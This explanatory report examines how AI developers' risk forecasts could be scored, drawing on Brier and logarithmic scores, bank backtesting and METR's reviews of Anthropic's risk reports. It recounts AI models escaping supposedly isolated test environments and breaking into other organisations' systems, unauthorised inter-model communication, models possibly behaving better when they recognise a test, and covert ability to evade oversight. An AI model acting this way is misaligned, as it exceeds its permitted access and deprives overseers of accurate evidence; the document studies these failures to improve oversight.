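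A smaller incident on the same platforms shows why detection and response need separate scores. A few contractors exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so the protections would have looked excellent to anyone who saw only the response time. But the access had been open for several weeks, and the company learned of it from an outside tip.

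Anthropic wrote that the contractor gap points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It could make this a forecast by giving, for example, a 40% probability that by the end of 2027 it will find another unfiltered route that has carried more than a million exchanges.

### Test environments that were not isolated

Developers remove a model's safeguards when they test how well it can hack, so isolating the test environment becomes one of the main protections. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). This prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs in which its own models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases of a model gaining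 unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

Both companies believed the environments were isolated, but they were wrong for different reasons. OpenAI's models got through a barrier, which is a failure of robustness, and a stronger barrier would have helped. Anthropic's models were working in an outside partner's environment where someone had left internet access open by mistake. This is a failure of coverage, and Anthropic needed someone to check that there was a barrier.

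Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence. The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If that sample had been one run in ten, the chance of it including at least one of the three incidents would have been 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

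Anthropic's first search of its records missed a set of runs with internet access, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that these runs contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, found no further cases.

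The 3/n formula can't be used here to show that such incidents happen less than once in 160 million runs. Many of those transcripts probably came from work in which the model could not reach the internet, and a search can miss an incident even when it covers the right record. Anthropic could measure this second problem by hiding records of 60 simulated incidents among the real ones. If the search found all 60, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 5%.

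Someone can also notice a failure without anyone acting on it. US Representative Greg Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that, by OpenAI's own account, one of its teams had seen models communicating without authorisation in late May. Nobody escalated the significance of this, and OpenAI did not disclose the break-in until 21 July. Casar also asked Anthropic again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in its test environments before 23 July, which its first reply had not answered. A detection forecast should therefore count a failure as detected only when someone with the authority to stop the work learns of it.

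Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment has no unintended connection, and to have the model try to get out under close supervision. The company could forecast the results of these checks, for example by giving a 70% probability that partners will find an unintended connection in no more than three of the first 300 environments they check in 2027. Each failed check would show that a claim of isolation was false before the evaluation began.

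## Scoring predictions when the worst events are rare

Once the date of such a forecast has passed, someone has to grade it with a scoring rule that gives forecasters no reason to publish numbers they don't believe. Meteorologists and statisticians have used two such rules since the 1950s.

### Two scoring rules

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. If p is the stated probability, o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, and N is the number of forecasts, then

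Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

The logarithmic score depends on r, the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever then happened:

logarithmic score = −(1/N) × Σ ln rᵢ.

Lower is better on both. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 on the Brier rule and 0.693 on the logarithmic rule.

Suppose a developer and an outside laboratory both forecast the same five invented events.

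| Event, within six months | Laboratory | Developer | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hired tester gets past the biology filter in under 60 hours | 60% | 90% | Yes |
| The next model passes half of a set of secret hacking tasks | 70% | 95% | Yes |
| Monitoring misses more than ten of 50 planted attacks | 20% | 5% | No |
| A partner finds an unintended internet connection in a test environment | 30% | 2% | Yes |
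| An outsider removes the filter from a released model | 10% | 1% | No |
| **Brier score** | **0.158** | **0.195** | |
| **Logarithmic score** | **0.480** | **0.826** | |

The developer was closer to the truth on four of the five events but scored worse under both rules, because it gave only a 2% probability to a connection that did exist. It did better than someone who always says 50% by the Brier score, but worse by the logarithmic score.

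The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier penalty for one forecast is at most 1, so if a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a penalty of 0.980 and one who gave it 0.01% gets 0.9998, which is almost the same. The logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2, and a forecast of 0% would get an infinite penalty. The logarithmic score is therefore better for rare, serious failures, but one surprise can outweigh years of good forecasts, so a developer could publish both scores.

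Under either rule, a forecaster can expect the best score by stating the probability it really believes. Suppose a developer believes that its filter has a probability q of failing and publishes p. Its expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The developer cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. The expected penalty under the logarithmic score is also lowest when p = q. But if the auditor averaged the absolute gaps instead of the squared ones, the expected penalty would be q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, and a developer that believed the risk was 20% would do best by publishing 0%.

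The Brier score gives a developer only a weak incentive to publish its true estimate, however. A developer that believes the risk is 20% but publishes 5% adds only 0.15² = 0.0225 to its expected penalty. It may accept that increase if a reassuring number helps it win a contract.

Calibration shows whether a forecaster tends to underestimate or overestimate risk, which neither score does, so readers can use it to adjust the forecaster's next probabilities. But calibration alone is a low standard. If 20 of 100 filters fail, a forecaster who gave each a 20% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. Another forecaster might say 10% for 80 filters, of which eight fail, and 60% for the other 20, of which twelve fail. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a better score, 0.12, and has also identified which filters need work.

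### How people read "unlikely"

Developers mostly describe risk in words, but these formulas need numbers, and people can read the same words as very different odds. In 1951, the staff of Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65:35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence, their odds ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

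Defining probability words doesn't ensure that readers understand them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that many people who read the panel's sentences put the figure much higher, even with the definitions available. Readers did better when the sentence gave the numbers beside the word. Official scales also differ. American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for 5% to 20%, so a 3% risk that counts as "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale is "almost no chance" on theirs.

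To score the word "low", an auditor would have to assign it a probability, and the score would depend on that choice. If the event happened, the logarithmic penalty would be 4.6 with "low" set to 1% and 1.6 with it set to 20%.

The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution, adds that ratings in words often mix facts with the feelings and preferences of whoever chose the rating. Such ratings don't allow a rational comparison between risks, and they leave out how one risk factor depends on another. All of these problems affect the most elaborate risk calculation that an AI developer has published.

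### Multiplying "low" by "very low"

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the risk that misaligned models would do catastrophic harm. It defined a model's computation as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has published for the model. It then divided most of the risk into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only in circumstances that testers might miss. For each kind,

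risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated.

As thezvi observed, this is an accounting identity, so it is true by definition. It is useful only if someone can measure the factors, which Anthropic described in words.

The table shows how two readers might interpret those words. The numbers are invented, and harm is measured in units of one catastrophe. Both readers take "likely to be mitigated" to describe the share of harm prevented, and assume a harm of 0.1 where Anthropic gave no rating.

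| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's ratings | Lower reading | Higher reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed; harm "low"; "likely to be mitigated" | 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 1 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 |
| Unknown, pervasive | "Very unlikely"; harm not rated; "somewhat likely to be mitigated" | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.0045 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm "low"; "likely to be mitigated" | 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 |
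| Total | | 0.0005 | 0.0105 |

One reader concludes that the expected harm equals that of a 1-in-2,000 chance of a catastrophe, and the other that it equals that of about a 1-in-95 chance. Their estimates differ by a factor of 21, though both readers stayed within the climate panel's definitions of "very unlikely" and "likely". A government might reasonably do nothing in response to the lower estimate and a great deal in response to the higher one.

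The factors also depend on each other. thezvi rejected the claim that Anthropic would probably mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, because such misalignment must already have escaped Anthropic's tests, and a company is unlikely to have contained something it never noticed. If the share left unmitigated is 0.9, the higher reading for that row doubles to 0.009. Anthropic itself acknowledges that its whole argument depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. If that claim is wrong, many of the other ratings are too low at once, so errors in different factors can't be relied on to cancel out.

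Anthropic's overall rating mixes facts with preferences. The claims together imply a "very low" risk, but Anthropic rated it "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised the rating from "very low" and had cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The caution was sensible, but a reader can't tell how much of the change came from a higher estimate and how much from caution. Anthropic could have separated the two by publishing a central estimate and a range.

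Outside reviewers can agree with a company that a risk is "low" and still disagree with the assessment behind that rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also thought on balance that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. In the formula, they relied mainly on the harm factor, which will grow as models improve. On automated AI research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, yet found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A forecast about the threshold would have exposed that difference, which the shared rating of "low" conceals.

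### How banks test their loss forecasts

Banks must report risk estimates to their supervisors and face penalties when the estimates are wrong. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, describes the rules in *Internal models approach*. A bank may use its own model to calculate how much capital it needs against trading losses, but it must test the model against results, a procedure called backtesting.

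Each day the bank states a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If it states $10 million and loses $12 million, that is a breach. The supervisor counts breaches over 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model should produce two or three in that time. The count determines a multiplier in the bank's capital requirement. The multiplier rises from 1.50 to 1.70 at five breaches, then with each further breach to 1.76, 1.83, 1.88, 1.92 and, at ten, 2.00.

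| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the true breach rate is 1% | Chance if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5–9 | Amber (formerly yellow) | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model at all. The chances in the table come from the binomial formula. For a correct model, the chance of leaving the green zone is

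P(X ≥ 5) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 10.8%.

About one accurate bank in nine therefore pays extra in a given year because of bad luck. A bank whose losses breach the limit twice as often as it says has a 43.9% chance of paying nothing extra. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* says that no single cut-off would keep both kinds of error low, so it includes a middle zone where the supervisor can ask for more information before acting. Several years of results also make inaccurate banks easier to identify. If each year were independent, the inaccurate bank would have only about an 8% chance of paying nothing extra for three years in a row.

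Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the bank's limit covers only 98% of days. If losses follow a normal distribution, a limit that covers 99% is about 13% higher, which is why the penalty is an increase of about 13%, from 1.50 to 1.70. The Committee notes that real losses have fatter tails and could require a larger increase.

Several details would be worth copying. If a bank cannot calculate its limit or its result for a day, that day counts as a breach, so missing data never helps the bank. (METR objected that Anthropic did the reverse when it treated a missing survey answer as a "no".) The bank must explain every breach in writing. It can have a breach disregarded only if it shows that a risk outside the model caused the loss and that it already holds separate capital for that risk exceeding the loss, and only if the supervisor does not object. The bank also has a reason not to inflate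 its limit, because higher modelled losses require it to hold more capital. An AI developer faces no similar penalty for exaggerating a risk rating to avoid criticism, and usually none for understating one.

Backtesting checks forecasts of the worst day in a hundred, so a bank can pass every year until a crash far outside that range ruins it. This limit matters a great deal for AI. The binomial figures also assume that breaches are independent, although bad days in markets tend to cluster.

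### Catastrophes and their precursors

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand and another puts it at one in a hundred. After ten quiet years, the evidence barely favours either. The chance of such a decade is 99.0% under the lower forecast and 90.4% under the higher one. The quiet record would become 20 times as likely under the lower forecast only after

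ln 20 ÷ ln(0.999/0.990) ≈ 330 years.

Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand with the 3/n bound would take 3,000 observations without an event. Brier scores do not help either, because the two forecasters' penalties differ by only 0.0001 in a year without an event.

Insurers face a version of this problem. Gen Re, a reinsurance company, considers a case in which code recommended by an AI system contains a hidden backdoor, and someone triggers it at every insured company at once. No insurer has recorded such a loss, so Gen Re holds that nobody can estimate its probability. An insurer can still calculate the most it would have to pay, which is $8 billion for 4,000 policies with a limit of $2 million each. Policy limits don't cap the total harm from a catastrophe caused by AI, so this method can't give a maximum for it.

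What forecasters can count are precursor events, the lesser failures that would come before a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects AI agents to get out of their test environments ten times a year. It thinks that one escape in ten will go unnoticed for a week, and that one in a thousand of those will end in catastrophe:

10 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.001, or one catastrophe in a thousand years.

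Within a year, an auditor could check the prediction of ten escapes. After three years, about three escapes should have gone unnoticed for a week, so the count would provide a little evidence about the one-in-ten estimate. Nothing short of a catastrophe in those three years would test the one-in-a-thousand estimate. If the real figure is one in a hundred, the yearly risk is 1%, but the developer's scores will look just as good. This final link remains an assumption, and a risk report should state it as a number so that others can at least dispute it.

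The link between precursors, such as escapes, and the worst events can also change. An escape by a model that hacks like a novice is less dangerous than one by a model that hacks better than any human, so the risk could rise while the number of escapes stays steady. A falling count might mean better barriers or worse detection. A model with the covert capabilities that Anthropic thinks unlikely would be the most worrying case, because its escapes would not appear in the count. A forecast about precursors should therefore come with a forecast about detection, which the developer can test with planted events.

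Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, doubts that anyone is ready to check risk predictions formally. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes companies' current claims about loss of control as too imprecise to "verify" or "disprove", and thinks it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk even for the next few months. She would rather have outside investigators produce and publish much more raw evidence. Her view partly supports precursor forecasts, because someone has to define and count the events first. It is also a reason not to choose those events too early, since a developer could get good at predicting whichever events were easiest to count in 2026 and learn little about the ones that matter in 2028.

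A different approach is to calculate the probability of a rare failure from the model itself. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes methods that would estimate how often a model behaves catastrophically without first finding an input that makes it do so. Because this quantity is mathematically well defined, researchers can test whether a method works. For instance, they could estimate how often a small model produces a harmless but very rare output, then run the model many millions of times and count how often that output appears. Such a method would give a probability only for a stated range of inputs, and attackers would look outside it.

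### Forecasts that change what happens

A conditional forecast lapses if its condition is never met. This is fair when the developer cannot influence the condition, but developers usually can. Suppose a company forecasts that each of 100 filters has a 10% chance of failing within a year if it is not replaced, and 30 of them would fail. If its engineers notice and replace 20 of the weak filters in time, those forecasts lapse. Of the remaining 80 filters, ten fail, or 12.5%, so the company looks well calibrated although it underestimated the failure rate by a factor of three. The company was right to replace the weak filters, but the remaining 80 are not a fair sample, so an auditor should at least publish how many forecasts lapsed and why.

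The forecast may also prompt the developer to replace the filter. Banks have a similar difficulty, because traders buy and sell after the model has calculated the day's limit. The Basel Committee therefore requires banks to compare the limit with both their actual result and the result they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's holdings unchanged. The supervisor uses whichever comparison gives more breaches over the year. An AI developer could do something similar by keeping a copy of every filter it replaces and having an outside laboratory attack the copy until the forecast's original date. The forecast would then resolve even though the old filter was no longer in public use.

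This works only for things a developer can preserve and test in isolation. Suppose OpenAI had forecast in early August 2026 that continuing all its work on Astra unchanged carried a 30% risk of another break-in. It then paused part of the work, so nobody can check that forecast against what would have happened without the pause. In such cases, the developer has to forecast something it can still measure after taking precautions, such as how often the model tries to break out of a closed test environment.

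Publishing a forecast can also make the event more likely. If a developer announces that a filter has a 60% chance of failing by March, more people may try to break it. The developer could avoid this by giving the forecast to an auditor and publishing it only after March.

### How many predictions are enough

Suppose a developer says that each event in a set has a 5% chance of happening, and an auditor suspects that the true rate is 10%. If the auditor accepts a 5% chance of wrongly accusing the developer and a 5% chance of missing the problem, the usual approximation for the number of independent predictions needed is

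n ≈ [1.645 × (√(0.05 × 0.95) + √(0.10 × 0.90)) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)]² ≈ 290.

By an exact calculation, the auditor needs about 300 predictions. The auditor would expect 15 events if the developer's 5% rate is right and 30 if the true rate is 10%, and would object at 22 or more. With only 150 predictions and a similar standard for objecting, the auditor would fail to detect a 10% rate about a quarter of the time.

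A developer that published ten such forecasts in every risk report, with a report every three to six months, would need between seven and fifteen years to reach 300. Large errors would show up much sooner, because about 20 forecasts are enough to tell a 5% rate from a 30% rate with reasonable confidence. One year of reports could therefore show that a developer's forecasts were badly wrong.

These figures assume that the outcomes are independent. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n predictions carry only as much information as

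n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of just 0.01 reduces 300 predictions to the equivalent of 75. With a correlation of 0.2, they are worth about five, and adding thousands more would not help, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ.

This limits what a developer can gain from copying the banks' daily schedule. An automated system could attack the developer's filter every working day and produce 250 results a year, but most of those results would depend on the same filter and the same attacker. The developer would learn more from fewer forecasts spread over different filters, testers and models. Developers could also pool their records. Ten companies with 30 varied forecasts each would have 300 in a year, enough to find out whether the industry as a whole understates its failure rates by half, but not which companies are responsible.

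## Who checks developers' predictions today

Scoring a forecast requires someone to record it, decide what happened and publish the result. No outside organisation yet does all three for an AI developer's risk estimates. Existing checks each cover part of the work. Anthropic's are the easiest to follow because the company grades its own goals in public, has promised to look back at some past decisions, and lets METR review its risk reports.

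### How Anthropic graded its own goals

Anthropic set the first goals in its safety roadmap on 19 February 2026. Its *Previous goals* (2026) shows the old wording of each goal beside the result, so readers can see whether the company changed the target. By 19 October, Anthropic had closed all five goals listed there. One of them, on ambitious security research, had by then become two separate projects.

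| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April | "Highly confident" | "Completed" by 2 April |
| Security project 1: plan an extremely secure research environment | 15 May, later 30 September | None | "Broadly achieved the substantive components" |
| Security project 2: build a prototype that proves which model produced an output | 30 September | None | "Broadly achieved the second goal in full" |
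| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | 1 April | "Highly confident" | "Completed" on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July | None | "Completed" by 8 July |
| Keep Claude in line with its published principles | 1 October | Moderate, but high for some parts | Retired on 19 October |
| Beat outside testers at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | "Moderate confidence" | "Completed" on 6 October |

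The jailbreak goal comes closest to a proper forecast. Anthropic wanted an internal method that would match or exceed the combined ability of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find ways past its filters. In February it said it would judge success with a report assessing whether Anthropic's own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders' findings. It had a technical plan but only moderate confidence in meeting the goal, because this was a research problem and progress might be hard to predict.

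Anthropic then ran paid contests against its biological-weapons filters from 20 April to 11 September. Its automated system beat the best human entries in 23 of 24 comparisons (eight questions on each of three generations of filter) and tied in the other. Anthropic met its deadline with 87 days to spare.

An outside judge would probably agree that the system did better than the best human entries. If it were no better than them and the comparisons were independent, its chance of winning all 23 untied comparisons would be 1 in 2²³, or about one in eight million. The comparisons are not independent, because they involve the same system and the same questions. But even if they were equivalent to only eight independent comparisons, the chance of winning all eight would be 1 in 256.

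The judge might still mark the goal as only partly met, because the goal covered filters for chemical and biological weapons and Anthropic reported results only for biological ones. Comparing the best entries also ignores how many different ways past the filter each side found. If the contestants had found thirty and the system only one, Anthropic would have learned more from the contestants, because it has to close every gap. Anthropic has promised a longer account, which could settle both points.

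The grades for the security projects are more generous. In April Anthropic planned to explore how its main work would run under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. The first phase, an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. Ten days before that, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September to put the resources into more general security improvements. In October it reported that it had made an inventory and built prototype environments, but "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work".

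A judge would first have to work out what the goal was. The physical controls were part of the whole project, but the September deadline applied only to the first phase. If only the first phase counts, Anthropic completed the inventory and went further by building prototypes, but its update does not mention the analysis of timelines. If the whole project counts, Anthropic left out a named part, the physical controls. In either case, a strict judge might write "partly met, four and a half months after the original date". Because Anthropic graded only the "substantive" components, it could decide afterwards which ones those were.

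"Broadly achieved the second goal in full" is an odd grade because "broadly" conflicts with "in full". Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular model, but stopped calling the technique "provable inference" because it thought it could get enough assurance in other ways. A judge would want to know whether the prototype provides proof, as the original goal required.

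Anthropic retired its alignment goal 18 days after the target date and never graded it. Its notes contain enough information to grade most parts of the goal. It kept its published principles up to date, and all its recent model reports included evidence from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It also checked a sample of its training data against the principles, found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. That may have been a reasonable decision, but the goal was to run the check.

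Anthropic also reworded this goal in July. It had originally planned to update the public principles within 90 days of a relevant internal update. Under the new wording, the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the updated principles. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a judge could fairly call it an extension, because the company must now train and deploy a model before the 90 days start.

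These disputes affect any score. Suppose "high" confidence means 90% and "moderate" means 60%. Anthropic expressed high confidence about starting the security projects, writing the data report and testing alignment by methods other than interpretability. It expressed moderate confidence about the jailbreak method, the interpretability work, and keeping the principles current while checking training data. If a judge fails Anthropic on the alignment tests and the data check, its Brier score is

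(2 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 0.36) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.25,

which is no better than saying 50% every time. If the judge passes the alignment tests, the score improves to 0.12. Six outcomes are far too few to judge calibration, but one disputed grade doubles the penalty, and at present Anthropic decides that grade.

Even the simpler goals are hard to check from outside. Anthropic's log does not record when the company published the policy proposals due on 1 July, only that it had completed the goal by 8 July. The data report is internal. Anthropic says in its roadmap that it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it cannot execute them. To check this, outsiders would need to know why staff abandoned a piece of work. Anthropic's full-time employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that helps choose the board) receive the unredacted roadmap, so they are better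 placed to object than the public.

### What Anthropic must look back at

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also requires the company to review past events in every risk report, including changed protections and missed goals. If Anthropic began using certain powerful models internally between reports, it must discuss whether those decisions still seem reasonable given what it has learned since.

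Judging a past decision by later information is close to an ex post review, which compares what someone predicted with what happened. The policy does not require such a review for risk estimates. If one report rates a risk "very low" and the next rates it "low", Anthropic has to justify the new rating but does not have to say whether the old one was a mistake.

About once a year, Anthropic will also commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a complete report on time without assessing whether the report's estimates were any good.

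Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of its risk reports assess whether a report contains enough information and is well reasoned, say where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and judge whether Anthropic's redactions are reasonable. They may also criticise earlier estimates, but this isn't part of their assigned task.

Anthropic must obtain such a review in only two situations. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, which it has had the power to do since April 2026. The second is when a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and redactions prevent outsiders from properly assessing the conclusions. Whether the second requirement applies therefore depends partly on Anthropic's own judgement about the threshold.

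### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in August 2026. Readers cannot tell from the new rating alone whether the February estimate was wrong or the facts had changed.

In February, Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. By August, according to Axios, the company was assessing Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it called Model 2, both of which its staff used heavily for coding and other work. In an April document, Anthropic had already described the risk as very low but higher than before. If the risk grew with the models, both ratings could have been right when they were made, "very low" in February and "low" in August.

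At the time of its February risk report, Anthropic had not yet discovered the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The report had used pre-release checks as part of its case that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The risk may still have been very low, but the estimate relied partly on checks that had missed serious misalignment.

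The two reports may not have rated exactly the same thing, either. Anthropic called the threat "sabotage" in February and "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. If the new category is broader, some of the increase could come from the change in definition.

Anthropic was clearer about its February rating for simpler chemical and biological weapons, which it corrected after finding that its filters had not covered contractors' traffic. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ai.rud.is called this a "quiet retroactive downgrade", but Anthropic did at least tell readers that the original estimate had been too low.

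Anthropic could do the same for every rating, much as a company restates last year's accounts after finding an error. It would publish the estimate it gave in February, the estimate it would now give for February's models, and its estimate for the current models. Suppose these were 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5%. Then

0.5 − 0.1 = (0.3 − 0.1) + (0.5 − 0.3),

so half of the increase would be a correction and the other half a real change. The restated figure would still be Anthropic's opinion, since no catastrophe would have tested it. But if the company had to correct its old estimates upwards in report after report, readers would learn that it tends to understate the risk.

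### What METR reviewed, and on what terms

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports began with a pilot in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models were very unlikely to contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had seen drafts with and without redactions. It published four more reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026.

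| Review in 2026 | What METR saw | Did METR agree with the rating? | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Yes: "very low but not negligible" | The model may behave better when it recognises a test |
| May: automated research by Opus 4.6 | Internal documents and details of a staff survey | Yes: "very low" | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
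| October: misalignment | The internal risk report only | Yes: "low" | The report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| November: automated research | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Yes: "low" for the models of 15 July | The models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic's rating all four times, but often for different reasons. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the February report. It agreed because its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the key fields, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had done so.

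A single correct estimate can come from bad reasoning and luck, so whether Anthropic had good grounds for its estimate in February is a separate question from whether the estimate looked right in May. METR's format helps to separate these questions. For each of five claims in the report, METR assessed the quality of the reasoning, the information provided and whether it agreed with the claim. It agreed with four claims, but found significant problems with the reasoning behind two of them. It was uncertain about the fifth, that a model's inability to automate research fully is enough to call the risk low.

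Later evidence, such as a period without known incidents, is weaker when nobody has searched all the records. In March, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic yet knew about the January break-in by an early version of the model. METR's statement was still accurate, because the break-in happened in a test and not in public use.

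The reviews also take time. METR started work on the May review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and published the result on 8 May, nine weeks after it began (METR, 2026). Anthropic's policy sets a target of 30 days for a full external review. The May review did not cover Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model, so it was already less useful when it appeared. It still improved the record. METR wrote a second version without two of its original criticisms because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, including its account of the staff survey.

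Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information from the May review and, because the process was still a pilot, a general right to veto its publication. It used neither. It had the same rights over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, and again made no redactions. An unused veto still matters because readers cannot know whether a reviewer softened a criticism to avoid it. Anthropic reduced this danger in the May review by letting METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if the review never came out.

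Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" because they had only the internal risk report to work from. They doubted that the methods behind the assessment would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If the review would probably have concluded "low" even when the risk was moderate, then the agreement between Anthropic and METR is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

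Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October 2026. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that six METR staff received company hardware, a workspace, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic could not veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it also had to keep more secret. It could freely give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR says much of the redacted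 evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Checkable predictions would ease this problem. Suppose Anthropic and METR had agreed in advance on a measure of how much AI speeds up the company's research, and Anthropic had forecast a 20% chance that the measure would exceed a certain level by October. METR could then have announced whether it had, without revealing the measurement or the methods behind it. That answer would tell competitors little but would be enough to score the forecast.

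In November, METR expressed doubt about the early warning threshold. If informed outsiders such as METR can reasonably disagree with Anthropic about such thresholds, the company's own conclusion is a poor basis for deciding when outside review should be compulsory.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Google DeepMind's includes a list of dated goals that are later graded. To check OpenAI's prediction that it would update its framework before a model became Critical, a reader has to compare several of the company's announcements. Google DeepMind's framework does not require a public record of how well its old alert thresholds worked.

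However, both companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. It assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without the company's knowledge or permission. METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

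METR has argued for assessing whole companies at regular intervals instead of reviewing each model once at release. Regular assessments suit predictions better, because an assessor can write down what it expects and check it in the next round. In its June progress report, METR (2026) plotted incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its instructions and how deceptively it behaved. If METR kept the same definitions, it could forecast the number of serious incidents in the next period and then count them. It would also need to estimate how many incidents the companies missed, because a company with poor monitoring would otherwise look safe.

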